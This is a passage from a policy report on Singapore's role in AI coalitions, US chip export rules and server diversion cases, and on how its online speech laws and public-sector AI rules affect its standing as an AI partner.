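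An agreement between Singapore and the United States would still leave out Malaysia, where the servers went next. On 24 November, Malaysia's trade ministry separately said that the country's investment agency would advise every data centre operator not to host, lease space to or serve the seven listed companies (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). This could isolate Megaspeed quickly, but it could also make the investigation harder if the company has to move its servers before anyone has matched their serial numbers to the original sales.

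## Which AI coalitions include Singapore, and on what terms?

Singapore has joined both the American-led Pax Silica coalition on AI supply chains and an international network of government bodies that test AI. It has not said whether it will join the rival organisation that China launched in July 2026. Some groupings admit countries based on their politics, others based on technical skill or a useful place in the chip trade, and China's is open to any state.

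| Grouping or rule | Date | Main test | Singapore's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum of Small States | 1992 | Small population | Founder |
| Global Partnership on AI | June 2020 | Support for shared principles | Founding member |
| "T-12" (proposal) | 2020 | Democracy and technological strength | Not on the list |
| Summit for Democracy | December 2021 | Democracy, loosely applied | No invitation |
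| Network of AI safety institutes | November 2024 | A government body that can help test advanced AI | Founding member |
| US chip-access tiers | January to May 2025 | Security ties and safeguards against diversion | Middle tier |
| Pax Silica | December 2025 | Value to the AI supply chain and willingness to work with the United States | Founding signatory |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | Open to any state | Has an invitation, no known decision |

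### Clubs of democracies

Proposals for a club of technology democracies became popular around 2020, when Western governments were arguing about whether to let the Chinese company Huawei build their 5G networks. In *Foreign Affairs* that year, Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine proposed a "T-12" of democracies that would coordinate technology policy. Their list included the United States, Japan, Germany, India, Israel and Finland, but not Singapore. It also left out Taiwan and the Netherlands, which matter more than Singapore to the production of advanced chips, so Singapore may not have been excluded because of its politics.

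Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar proposal for AI in a 2024 essay. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain, keep its lead over rivals, and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei did not list the members. Singapore could perhaps have joined as one of the supporting countries, but its leaders would have found the condition awkward because they object to outsiders promoting one political model.

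No government has built a club of democracies for AI. The closest precedent is the Summit for Democracy, which President Biden hosted online in December 2021. His administration invited about 110 governments, including those of Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Timor-Leste, but not Singapore's. It did not apply a strict test of democracy, since Freedom House rated three of the invited countries (Angola, Iraq and the Democratic Republic of the Congo) "Not Free" at the time, and Singapore "Partly Free". Governments used the summit mainly to make pledges about their own conduct, so Singapore lost some prestige but no access to technology.

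Coalitions that appeal to democratic values do not always exclude Singapore. In June 2020 it became a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI, whose members promised to support AI consistent with human rights and "shared democratic values". The partnership required members to endorse its principles but did not assess their elections. Membership gave Singapore a part in discussions of AI policy, and it contributed its experience of writing guidance for companies. The partnership has since merged its work with that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries to which Singapore does not belong.

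### The network of AI safety institutes

Singapore was one of ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, along with Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United States. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* describes the members as government bodies. In practice, a member needs an organisation that can help measure advanced AI. Skill is not the only consideration, since China has capable laboratories and is not in the network.

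The members renamed the network after talks in San Diego in late 2025. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. British officials attribute the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name also suits the Trump administration, which had already removed "safety" from the name of the American institute.

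The network does technical work. It has published agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations, in which software runs the tests. Its members met in Seoul in 2026 alongside a major machine-learning conference, according to the UK AI Security Institute (2026). In July the network also issued the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, with advice for outside evaluators (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026).

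Singapore contributes staff, test tasks and knowledge of Asian languages. For example, it worked with Korea on a study of data leaks, following an earlier exercise with other members. In return, it helps write methods that foreign customers may later expect its testing firms to use, which is valuable because Singapore is trying to build an export business in AI testing. But membership does not entitle Singapore to buy chips or examine the internals of an American company's models.

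### The 2025 chip tiers

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Framework for AI Diffusion, which sorted countries into three tiers by how many AI chips they could buy. Singapore was in the middle tier with most of the world, below the 18 closest US partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, which could buy chips with few limits. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could get almost none.

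Each country in the middle tier had a general allowance of 790 million units of "total processing performance" up to the end of 2027. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the allowance was enough for roughly 50,000 H100s. A government could double its country's allowance by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and security. Small orders did not count towards the allowance, and companies that passed an American security review could get separate allowances.

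By the rough estimate given earlier, Megaspeed's affiliates imported more than twice that many chips across the region. A Singapore company planning to import on a similar scale would have needed American approval. Large American cloud companies could have kept building in Singapore, but the rule limited the share of their computing power they could put in any one middle-tier country.

The administration based the top tier on safeguards against diversion and shared security interests. Being a democracy was not enough to qualify, since Switzerland, Portugal, Poland, Israel and India were all in the middle tier with Singapore. A country that declines to enforce unilateral American controls would probably have struggled to move up, regardless of how democratic its elections were.

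The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect. Pax Silica followed seven months later. The Carnegie Endowment describes it as a complete reversal, because the US government promised its trusted partners access to the full range of American AI technology. As of March 2026, when Carnegie was writing, the promise came with no licensing requirements.

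### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Singapore signed its founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. Singapore's digital ministry lists Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the United States as the other signatories and describes the declaration as non-binding (MDDI, 2025). The signatories hope to build trusted information networks, including data centres and fibre-optic cables (Ng, 2025, *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*).

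In 2025, Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica, which Ang calls an AI "inner circle" in *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (2025). Its large chip industry was an obvious qualification. The Philippines joined in April 2026, bringing minerals and a 4,000-acre site for an industrial zone. By August, Pax Silica had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, an American technology policy think tank.

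The later members confirm that Pax Silica is not limited to democracies. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Kazakhstan and two hereditary monarchies, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that critics call the membership inconsistent, partly because Canada and Mexico are missing.

Singapore's contribution to the initiative is unclear. In January 2026, Louis Chua, an opposition member of parliament, asked about the government's contributions, the companies involved and the targets. MDDI (2026) replied that participants at the summit had discussed opportunities in advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure, but named no contribution, company or target. Singapore's main contribution so far may be that it signed at the start, which gave the initiative a respected Southeast Asian member.

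The benefits of membership are a little clearer. Members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026). American officials also plan a "Pax Pass" that would speed up the handling of approved AI goods shipped through Panama. The pass could help some exporters, but it would do little for servers moving between Singapore and Malaysia.

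Two events in 2026 showed that Pax Silica members could count on little protection from US controls. In June the US Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off every foreign national from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with no exemption for Pax Silica members. *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* (Simanjuntak 2026), a brief for the Asia Society Policy Institute, reports that the department gave no warning and has since reversed the decision. In November BIS imposed the licence requirement for advanced chips on Singapore and four other countries, treating Singapore as a diversion risk even though Pax Silica treated it as a trusted partner. Singapore appears to be the only Pax Silica signatory among the five.

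### China's rival organisation

China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with 29 founding members, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its stated priorities are to train people and share technology, match countries' needs with suppliers, and support the UN's work on AI. It also promotes open-source AI. Any state can join, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy.

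By early August WAICO had 37 members, including seven from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN): Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam. Invitations to the 2021 Summit for Democracy seem a poor guide to later AI partnerships. Biden invited four Southeast Asian governments, and two of them, Malaysia and Indonesia, have joined China's organisation. Singapore was not invited, but it helped found the American one.

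Singapore has also been invited to join WAICO. MDDI (2026) told parliament on 9 September 2026 that it would consider the offer alongside its other dealings with China and its work in other AI groupings. No decision appears to be public.

There are good arguments for joining WAICO. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, thinks membership would give Singapore more say over AI standards if the organization proves substantial and independent. Miguel Alberto Gomez of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy adds that Singapore could obtain technology it cannot develop alone and become less dependent on the United States. Both views appear in a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026), which also relays analysts' warnings that the United States might respond with technology sanctions.

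Chong's condition matters because WAICO was still settling its leadership in August. SESEC questions whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or simply spread Chinese standards. Singapore would gain less from a seat in an organisation where China had already decided the outcome.

The warning about an American response also has some basis. In August Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed a separate American statement on AI opportunity. The draft urges them to "choose deliberately" and rules out belonging to both Pax Silica and initiatives with conflicting expectations. It does not name China, but an American official told Reuters that the point was that countries cannot have it both ways. Kazakhstan was the only country known to be in both groups. The draft had no date, and there seems to be no report that the State Department sent it.

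WAICO's founding agreement also lets its council grant observer status to non-member states. As an observer, Singapore could follow WAICO's work and argue for compatible standards without joining. American officials might still object, but the draft letter refers to membership.

### Southeast Asia and small states

Singapore has more influence in groups that include neither the United States nor China, such as ASEAN. ASEAN membership is based on geography, so its members range from democracies to Myanmar's military-backed government and one-party Vietnam. Singapore led the work on ASEAN's guide to AI governance and ethics, which the region's digital ministers endorsed in February 2024. A supplement on generative AI followed a year later. Like Singapore's own framework, the guide is voluntary. Singapore's companies benefit if neighbouring countries adopt rules the companies already follow.

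ASEAN also finished negotiating a Digital Economy Framework Agreement in May 2026, which is meant to align digital trade rules more closely. The signing is planned for November. Simanjuntak suggests that ASEAN could use these common standards to bargain as a group with the United States, for example for advance notice of US restrictions on access to frontier models. She thinks the odds are poor because several members have already made their own deals on minerals. Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) is more hopeful but says the region first has to get organised. It has not yet done so, and MDDI confirmed in September that ASEAN had no common position on WAICO or Pax Silica.

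The Forum of Small States gives Singapore a much wider audience. Singapore started this informal UN group in 1992, and it now has 108 members. Singapore later added a digital programme, and in 2024 it worked with Rwanda to publish an AI playbook for small states. The playbook collects members' experience of problems that small governments share, such as a lack of specialists and data. In return for this help, Singapore gets a hearing from more than half of the UN's members.

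Singapore may need their support for a more ambitious plan. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN that countries needed common rules and testing standards for AI, and possibly a new international institution (CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026)). A UN agreement would suit Singapore particularly well, since it already enforces multilateral rules and would not have to choose between American and Chinese ones.

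### Working ties with China

Singapore and China cooperate on AI outside WAICO. The two governments have held a Digital Policy Dialogue since 2024, and Chinese researchers helped write the Singapore Consensus. On 22 November 2026, China's vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, met Lawrence Wong in Singapore and offered deeper cooperation on AI (Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier says China ready to strengthen AI, green development cooperation* (2026)). BIS filed its blacklisting of Megaspeed the next day.

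Chinese technology companies use Singapore as a base for business abroad. TikTok has a headquarters there, and Alibaba runs much of its international cloud business from the city. Some start-ups have moved there altogether, including Manus, which makes AI agents and shifted its headquarters from China in 2025. Meta agreed to buy Manus that December, and China's commerce ministry then announced a review of whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment.

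The review showed that Chinese law can still apply to a company after it moves to Singapore, much as American law still applies to a server after it is shipped there. In August 2026 a member of parliament, Yip Hon Weng, asked how the government would protect Singapore-based companies from foreign "regulatory overreach" and preserve the country's reputation as a neutral hub. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong began MTI's *Written reply to PQ on protecting Singapore-domiciled companies from foreign regulatory overreach* (2026) by accepting that states can make laws about conduct abroad.

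Singapore also builds on Chinese models. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asia, by training open-weight models further on text in regional languages. Earlier versions were based on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. In November 2025 the programme released one based on Alibaba's Qwen, but it has also kept a Gemma version.

This was a practical choice, because training a large model from scratch costs far more than adapting one, and Qwen already handled many Asian languages. Qwen was also popular. The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reports more than three billion downloads of Qwen models in six months, against 418 million for Gemma during 2026. Alibaba could stop releasing new models, though it cannot take back one that AI Singapore has already downloaded. Martina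 reports that China's government is considering limits on foreign access to some leading models.

### What the groupings selected for

Singapore was excluded or given worse terms only where organisers judged its politics or American officials judged whether it could be trusted to safeguard chips. Exclusion on political grounds has done it little harm, because no group of democracies has controlled anything it needed. The American judgments matter more, because the 2025 tiers would have limited Singapore's chip purchases and the 2026 licence rule already gives American officials a say in many of them.

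Technical groupings have treated Singapore much better. It could offer the network of AI safety institutes a working test programme, and it could offer Pax Silica a chip industry and a well-run port. Neither contribution depends on competitive elections. But judging countries by their role in supply chains can also count against Singapore, because its port is also useful to smugglers.

These categories overlap somewhat. Most members of the safety institutes' network are democracies, and the United States chose most of its first Pax Silica partners from its allies. Shared politics may have helped those countries trust each other. Singapore's membership shows only that the organisers either made an exception or did not require members to be democracies.

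### Not choosing sides

Singapore says its foreign policy is not to choose between the great powers. Balakrishnan told parliament in February 2026 that Singapore would sometimes have to say no to larger countries, and that this was "not about choosing sides, but about upholding principles" (MFA (2026)). In practice, the government judges each agreement separately. MDDI told parliament that its decisions depend on an initiative's aims, its fit with existing commitments, and Singapore's overall interests.

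Singapore has signed the American declaration, has not joined the Chinese organisation, and lets American forces use its air and naval bases, so it is not equally distant from both powers. Simanjuntak sees Pax Silica as a way for Singapore to avoid leaning too far towards China, one of its largest trading partners, without giving up much. She cites a 2026 survey by ISEAS, a Singapore research institute, in which 66.3 per cent of Singaporean respondents would pick China over the United States if forced to choose, up from 47.1 per cent a year earlier. The survey covers people in fields such as business, government and academia, not the general public. A government that openly sided with the United States would still have many influential people to persuade.

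Being acceptable to everyone can also be profitable. Sergi and Chen (2026), in *How Singapore can become the 'Switzerland of chips'*, argue that the city could be a neutral place where chips, capital, talent and data come together. The comparison is optimistic. Switzerland's neutrality did not get it into the top tier in 2025, and Singapore cannot guarantee neutral access to chips whose export another country controls.

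Singapore's policy works best while agreements remain non-binding and the United States and China tolerate overlapping memberships. A State Department ultimatum would end that tolerance. Singapore could then decline WAICO, which would be easier than leaving Pax Silica, but China would see this as siding with the United States. A binding version of Pax Silica would be even harder for Singapore to handle. Martina reports that the initiative aims to push partners towards export controls, which conflicts with Singapore's refusal to enforce unilateral ones. The planned mechanism for American enforcement may help Singapore delay deciding whether to enforce such controls.

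Dylan Loh, a foreign policy scholar at Nanyang Technological University, says such pressure is not new but the major powers are now "much more prepared" to apply it in public (NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026)). That makes quiet compromises harder, and Singapore will soon be more exposed to the pressure. It will chair ASEAN in 2027 and plans to seek deeper integration and wider partnerships, according to CNA's *Singapore to push for deeper ASEAN integration, wider partnerships as bloc chair* (2026). Shah's *AI can unlock opportunities for ASEAN and China* (2026) reports that China has proposed making 2027 the Year of ASEAN-China AI Cooperation. If ASEAN accepts, Singapore will lead the region's AI talks with China while it asks American officials for chip licences.

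## Does Singapore's political system make it a better or a worse AI partner?

Singapore's political system makes it a steady partner but also limits what outsiders can learn about the state's own use of AI. Little evidence suggests that the system caused the diversion of AI servers, since traders have allegedly used the same methods on routes through the United States, Taiwan and Malaysia.

### The arguments for inclusion

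Supporters of Singapore's system point first to its continuity. The party that published the country's first AI governance framework in 2019 is still in power and still adding to it, so a foreign government can expect to deal with the same negotiators in five years. The United States, by contrast, issued a rule on access to chips in January 2025 and dropped it that May. But elections need not disrupt technical work. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, survived a change of government in 2024. A secure government can also keep a policy its partners dislike, such as Singapore's refusal to enforce unilateral export controls.

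Supporters also point to capable agencies. Lim How Khang, who teaches law and computer science at Singapore Management University, argues in *Assurance as Infrastructure* that existing laws, targeted measures and measurable testing can keep AI safe without an overarching AI law. The government agrees. Singapore Law Watch's *Shaping robust governance of AI*, which puts the government's case, concedes that AI Verify is "by no means a perfect tool" but presents it as better than worrying and doing nothing. But *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, questions whether existing laws and voluntary guidelines are enough for the riskier uses of AI.

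In *Governing intelligence*, Allen, Loo and Luna (2025), three other scholars at the same university, think the approach may appeal to other countries but warn that those countries would have to allow for different social and institutional conditions. Companies in Singapore expect to deal with the same ministries for decades, which gives them a reason to follow voluntary guidance. The same guidance might achieve much less in a country where the regulator is weak or the next government might scrap it.

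Singapore's commercial courts are easier to defend. An American cloud company in a dispute with a Singapore supplier can expect a competent judgment, and buyers who lie to server makers risk prosecution. But the courts' skill with contracts does little to help a resident who wants to challenge a state agency's use of an algorithm.

Finally, Singapore can talk to both Washington and Beijing. This helped produce the Singapore Consensus, which is useful though not binding. Officials also see wide contacts as insurance. After the United States temporarily cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, an opposition member of parliament, Kenneth Tiong, asked how Singapore would secure access in future. MDDI (2026) replied that it would work with several providers and keep arguing for an open AI ecosystem. A sceptic in Washington might call this hedging and worry that what Singapore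 learns about American technology could reach China. No such leak by Singapore's government appears to be public, but the worry alone could limit what American officials share.

### The arguments for caution

Critics worry mainly about mistakes by the state itself. If the police misuse a camera network or an agency's model wrongly denies people benefits, someone outside the government has to find out and be able to say so. Singapore has no freedom of information law, and the opposition holds about a tenth of the seats in parliament, so a partner would depend heavily on the government's own account of any mistakes.

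A Rest of World article, summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, describes Singapore as a surveillance state in the making. It argues that people have been slow to question this because the government uses its laws on online falsehoods and foreign interference to control what they say about its technology.

Officials reply that these laws deal with lies and covert foreign campaigns, and that critics remain free to disagree with policy. The table compares the two laws with a newer one on election deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video).

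| Law | Who decides | How to challenge a decision | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 (POFMA) | Any minister | Apply to the minister, then the High Court | 92 cases and 146 correction directions by 1 July 2026 |
| Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act 2021 (FICA) | Home affairs minister, for orders about online content | Apply to the minister, then a Reviewing Tribunal | One published set of directions, covering 95 accounts |
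| Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act 2024 | The Returning Officer, who runs the election | No special appeal in the ministry's summary | No published count of orders |

### Online falsehoods

Under POFMA, a minister can act against a false statement of fact communicated in Singapore if the minister thinks doing so is in the public interest. The usual order is a correction direction, which requires the speaker to post a notice that the statement is false but allows the original to stay up.

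The official tally supports the government's claim to have used the law with some restraint. According to the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026), ministers have never issued a stop communication direction, which can force a speaker to remove a statement, though they have ordered internet providers to block access five times. More than half of the 38 cases between January 2020 and March 2023 concerned COVID-19. But ministers did not use the law less once the pandemic eased. Of the other 54 cases, all but a few from late 2019 date from the 39 months after March 2023.

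A speaker who wants to challenge a direction must first ask the minister to cancel it and can then go to the High Court. The Act didn't specify who had to prove what, as I-CONnect's *Giving Substance to Singapore's Fake News Law* points out. The Court of Appeal settled this in 2021, when it ruled on challenges by the opposition Singapore Democratic Party and The Online Citizen, an independent news site. Singapore Courts' *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA* explains that the speaker must first show a reasonable suspicion that there are grounds to set the direction aside, and the minister must then answer. The judges can decide whether a statement is false, but they leave the question of public interest to the minister.

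The court also held that a direction can stand if just one of several reasonable readings of a statement is false. The Singapore Democratic Party had written of a "rising proportion" of local professionals losing their jobs. The judges found that some readers would take this to mean a rising number, which was false, and upheld the correction. The party won on another point. A minister had read "local" in one of its charts as including permanent residents, but the judges found that readers would take it to mean citizens only.

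This standard is demanding for a journalist writing about a government AI system. Suppose a site reports that an agency's fraud detector is wrongly flagging "more people", when the error rate has risen but the number of errors has fallen. The story could receive a correction notice even if it is right about the problem.

The Online Citizen received 24 correction directions in six years and challenged three, all unsuccessfully, according to a joint statement by MDDI (2026) and the law ministry. The government takes this as proof that the site is unreliable. It may well be, but a small outlet has little money for lawsuits, so its decision not to challenge the other directions does not prove that it accepts them.

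A minister can declare a site that repeatedly carries falsehoods a "Declared Online Location". The site may keep publishing, but it must carry a warning and its operator may not profit from it. In June 2026 the digital minister declared two more sites run by the operator of The Online Citizen, which the ministry described as attempts to get around an earlier declaration (MDDI's *The Online Citizen's (TOC) Alternate Website and Heidoh's Website* (2026)). Advertisers must keep paid content on them from reaching people in Singapore, and supporters may not fund them. Both sites had received directions in March over stories about the attorney-general's reappointment and a minister's answers in parliament. A list from the POFMA Office (2025) also includes the Transformative Justice Collective, which campaigns against the death penalty.

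The outlets that have lost income this way are small, critical and more likely than most to investigate the state. Even if every correction was accurate, the law makes factual mistakes much more expensive for them than for a newspaper with a legal department.

### Foreign interference

FICA lets the home affairs minister order platforms to block accounts or content when the minister suspects a covert foreign campaign. A person who receives an order has 30 days to ask the minister to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the minister refuses, the person can appeal to a Reviewing Tribunal for a fee of S$200, according to the home affairs ministry's guide, *Resources*. A Supreme Court judge chairs the tribunal, but the ordinary courts can review its decisions only on procedural grounds.

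The Workers' Party objected to this arrangement when parliament debated the law. In MHA's *Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Bill Wrap-Up Speech*, the minister asked whether the party also wanted to abolish the tribunals that parliament had set up under other laws. His point about consistency was fair, but most of those tribunals do not hear cases about political speech.

Singapore faces a real threat of foreign interference. In June 2026 it ordered platforms to block posts attacking its Indian community, and a minister said the posts probably came from a China-based platform (South China Morning Post's *Singapore orders social media platforms to block anti-Indian posts* (2026)). Yet the government has seldom used FICA's online powers in public. As of January 2026, MHA's *FICA HIC Directions Issued* listed only the July 2024 order to five platforms to block 95 accounts. The list excludes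 orders that make companies hand over technical information.

Under another part of the Act, officials can designate people or groups as "politically significant" and make them disclose their foreign links. They did this to the businessman Philip Chan in 2024. People can appeal against a designation only to the minister.

The government can also keep out foreign critics without using FICA. In May 2026 a member of parliament asked whether it had used FICA against people linked to Malaysian civil society groups and whether those refused entry could appeal. Shanmugam said the government had not used the Act against them but had stopped them from entering when they tried to interfere (MHA's *Formal recourse and review avenues for individuals barred entry to Singapore* (2026)). He did not say whether they could appeal.

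Rest of World's claim therefore looks too strong as it applies to FICA. The government's first published direction under the Act came more than two years after the article. The law could still make people cautious, but there is no public sign that officials had used it to suppress debate about technology.

### Election deepfakes

The third law is narrower. From the day the government issues the writ for an election until the polls close, nobody may publish online election advertising that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not. The ban covers edited photographs and dubbed recordings as well as AI fakes, according to MDDI's *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* (2024). The Returning Officer can order a person or platform to remove the material. The prime minister appoints this officer, who is a public servant, according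 to a report on Magzter.

The law protects opposition candidates as much as the PAP's, since any candidate can complain. Candidates who knowingly make a false complaint can lose their seats. Individuals face up to a year in prison, a fine of up to S$1,000, or both, and platforms can be fined up to S$1 million (Baker McKenzie's *Singapore ban on the publication, boosting, sharing and reposting of deepfake content*). If the officer wrongly removed someone's genuine video, that person could ask a court to review the decision, but a nine-day campaign would probably be over first.

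The law came into force in January 2025, in time for that year's election (The Star's *Singapore enforces law to tackle fake online election ads* (2025)). Teo said afterwards that Singapore had largely avoided a spike in malicious deepfakes, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Laws alone not enough to combat deepfakes and misinformation, says minister*. The law may have deterred people from making them, or few people may have planned to.

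### Can the press expose failures?

The chip cases are a fair test of how well outsiders can scrutinise what happens in Singapore. Police had been investigating Megaspeed for about eight months before the New York Times made the case widely known. Foreign news organisations also did much of the investigative reporting that followed.

Reporting on the court cases has been fairly open, even in The Online Citizen, whose *Fourth individual charged in Singapore over fraud conspiracy linked to Nvidia chips* (2026) set out the charges and the American pressure on Singapore in detail. But a fraud case against private traders doesn't embarrass ministers much.

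Singapore's contact-tracing system, TraceTogether, is a better test because the government itself was at fault. In 2020 ministers assured people that the government would use the data only to trace COVID-19 contacts. In January 2021 a minister disclosed that police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations, but only because a member of the ruling party asked about it in parliament. Many users were angry, and within weeks parliament passed a law limiting police use of the data to serious crimes. Parliament and public opinion did check the government in this case, but only after more than half the population had joined, relying on a wrong assurance.

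Singapore's press is constrained, but the constraints matter more for stories about ministers and agencies than for stories about companies. A foreign partner can learn enough about smuggling from court records and the international press, but has fewer sources on how the state uses AI.

### What rules bind the government's own AI?

By November 2025 about 80 per cent of Singapore's 150,000 public officers had used Pair Chat, the government's general chatbot, according to MDDI (2025). In August 2026 a member of parliament asked how many agencies had deployed generative AI. MDDI (2026) replied that almost 70 per cent of officers used AI regularly, but that a simple count of systems would not be a meaningful measure of progress. That is reasonable for judging productivity, but someone who wants to know which systems affect residents still needs a list.

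Most of these tools draft letters and summarise documents, but surveillance raises harder questions. Asia Society describes plans for smart lamp posts with cameras and sensors from several agencies, which could detect unruly crowds, speeding e-scooters and haze. AI would analyse the pooled data. The system could help a town planner place a crossing, but it could also help police follow a protest in a country where people need a permit for most outdoor protests.

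AI Verify does not limit such uses. Public agencies can use it, but the scheme does not require them to. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Singapore's main AI frameworks are voluntary for public and private organisations alike, and that agencies' actual obligations are in an internal manual known as IM8 and in ministry circulars. Some agencies also take on more voluntarily, such as the National Library Board and the Health Promotion Board, which are adopting new guidance on telling users how AI handles their data (Techgoondu's *Singapore sets AI-specific privacy guidelines but avoids prescribed rules* (2026)).

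The internal rules have some force. MDDI (2026) said in May that the government tests AI tools for safety and accuracy before officers use them, and that officers remain responsible for what they write. The government also requires technical and contractual safeguards that depend on how sensitive the data is. But MDDI's reply cited no published test results, so residents have to trust that the tests were good, just as customers have to trust a company that keeps its AI Verify report private.

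Data protection follows the same pattern. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act applies to companies but not to public agencies, and in 2019 the opposition member Sylvia Lim asked whether that exemption should end. MCI (2019), the digital ministry's predecessor, defended it by arguing that an officer can decide a family's application for financial help quickly because other agencies share data. It said nobody expects competing companies to do the same. A separate law makes it a crime for officials to misuse data, and agencies face mandatory audits.

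The example shows why agencies need to share data, but not why they should be exempt from an outside regulator. Parliament could allow sharing and still let the privacy commission investigate complaints. Instead, it widened the sharing in January 2026 to include trusted partners outside government. Smart Nation's *Government Personal Data Protection Policies* (2020) also reserves the right to update the rules without publishing the changes.

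The government also has not promised to keep a human in charge of automated decisions. In July 2026 Alex Yeo, a member of parliament, asked whether it would require human oversight of such decisions when they seriously affect people. MDDI (2026) pointed to existing laws and sector guidelines and said it would keep studying the question.

The critics are therefore right that Singapore's best-known AI governance focuses more on firms than on the state. Officials do work under binding instructions and criminal law, but outsiders cannot readily check whether they comply. Democracies also have gaps in how they govern the state's use of AI. The European Union's AI Act, for example, covers public authorities but exempts systems used only for national security.

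### Did the political system cause the diversion cases?

Singapore is a big trading hub, and its government does not enforce other countries' export controls. Either fact could plausibly explain the server cases, which critics sometimes treat as evidence that a state like Singapore can't be trusted with advanced chips. Each explanation would lead us to expect something different.

| Explanation | What we would expect | What has happened |
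|---|---|---|
| Political system | Diversion mainly through hybrid regimes and autocracies; little action against local traders | Alleged routes also cross democracies; Singapore has charged five people and six companies |
| Trading hub | Diversion wherever many resellers and forwarders handle servers, whatever the politics | Cases in or through Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan |
| Policy on foreign controls | More diversion where officials do not check exports of AI chips, and less once they start | Most of the alleged shipments came before Malaysia's permit rule, so it is too early to tell |

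The largest publicly charged diversion case began in a democracy. On 19 March 2026 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment against Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, many of the servers were assembled in the United States, shipped to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan and delivered to an unnamed company in Southeast Asia. That company allegedly had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. Servers worth at least US$510 million went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

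As in Singapore's Aperia case, the buyer allegedly lied about being the end user, but the American scheme was more elaborate. Prosecutors say the defendants put thousands of dummy servers in warehouses to fool the manufacturer's auditors, then reused some for a US Commerce Department inspection. Cameras recorded two men moving serial number labels with a hair dryer. The United States has the strictest controls on these chips and the most powerful agencies for enforcing them, yet the scheme allegedly ran for about two years with the help of a director of an American company. The company had been in trouble over export rules once before (Fortune, 2026).

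In another American case that month, prosecutors charged two US citizens and a Chinese national with conspiring to buy chips from a California company and ship them to China through Thailand (MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (2026)). These are all allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

We don't know where the Southeast Asian company in the Liaw case was based. When the opposition MP Louis Chua asked whether Singapore was involved, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs replied on 8 April that the United States had not approached it with any such information. We therefore can't count the case for or against Singapore.

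The political explanation fits these cases poorly. Taiwan is a liberal democracy, and V-Dem classifies Malaysia as a democracy too. Singapore's police raided 22 locations after an anonymous tip-off, and no public evidence suggests that the ruling party protected any of the traders. The most prominent allegation of outside influence over a chip investigation concerns the US Commerce Department, which reportedly paused its Megaspeed inquiry after a call from Nvidia's top lawyer.

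American policymakers do not seem to blame political systems either. In March 2026 lawmakers urged the Commerce Department to suspend licences for advanced Nvidia chips to several Southeast Asian countries, which The Online Citizen lists as Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. The licence rule that followed in November covered Brazil, a democracy, but not Vietnam, a one-party state.

The trading hub explanation fits better. A smuggler wants a place where an order for hundreds of servers looks normal and a freight company can move them on within days, and Singapore and Malaysia both offer this. But investigators look hardest at busy hubs, so they are likely to miss diversion elsewhere. Geography helped make Singapore a hub, but the same government has also spent decades making it quick to set up a company and move goods through the port, so the political system may have contributed indirectly.

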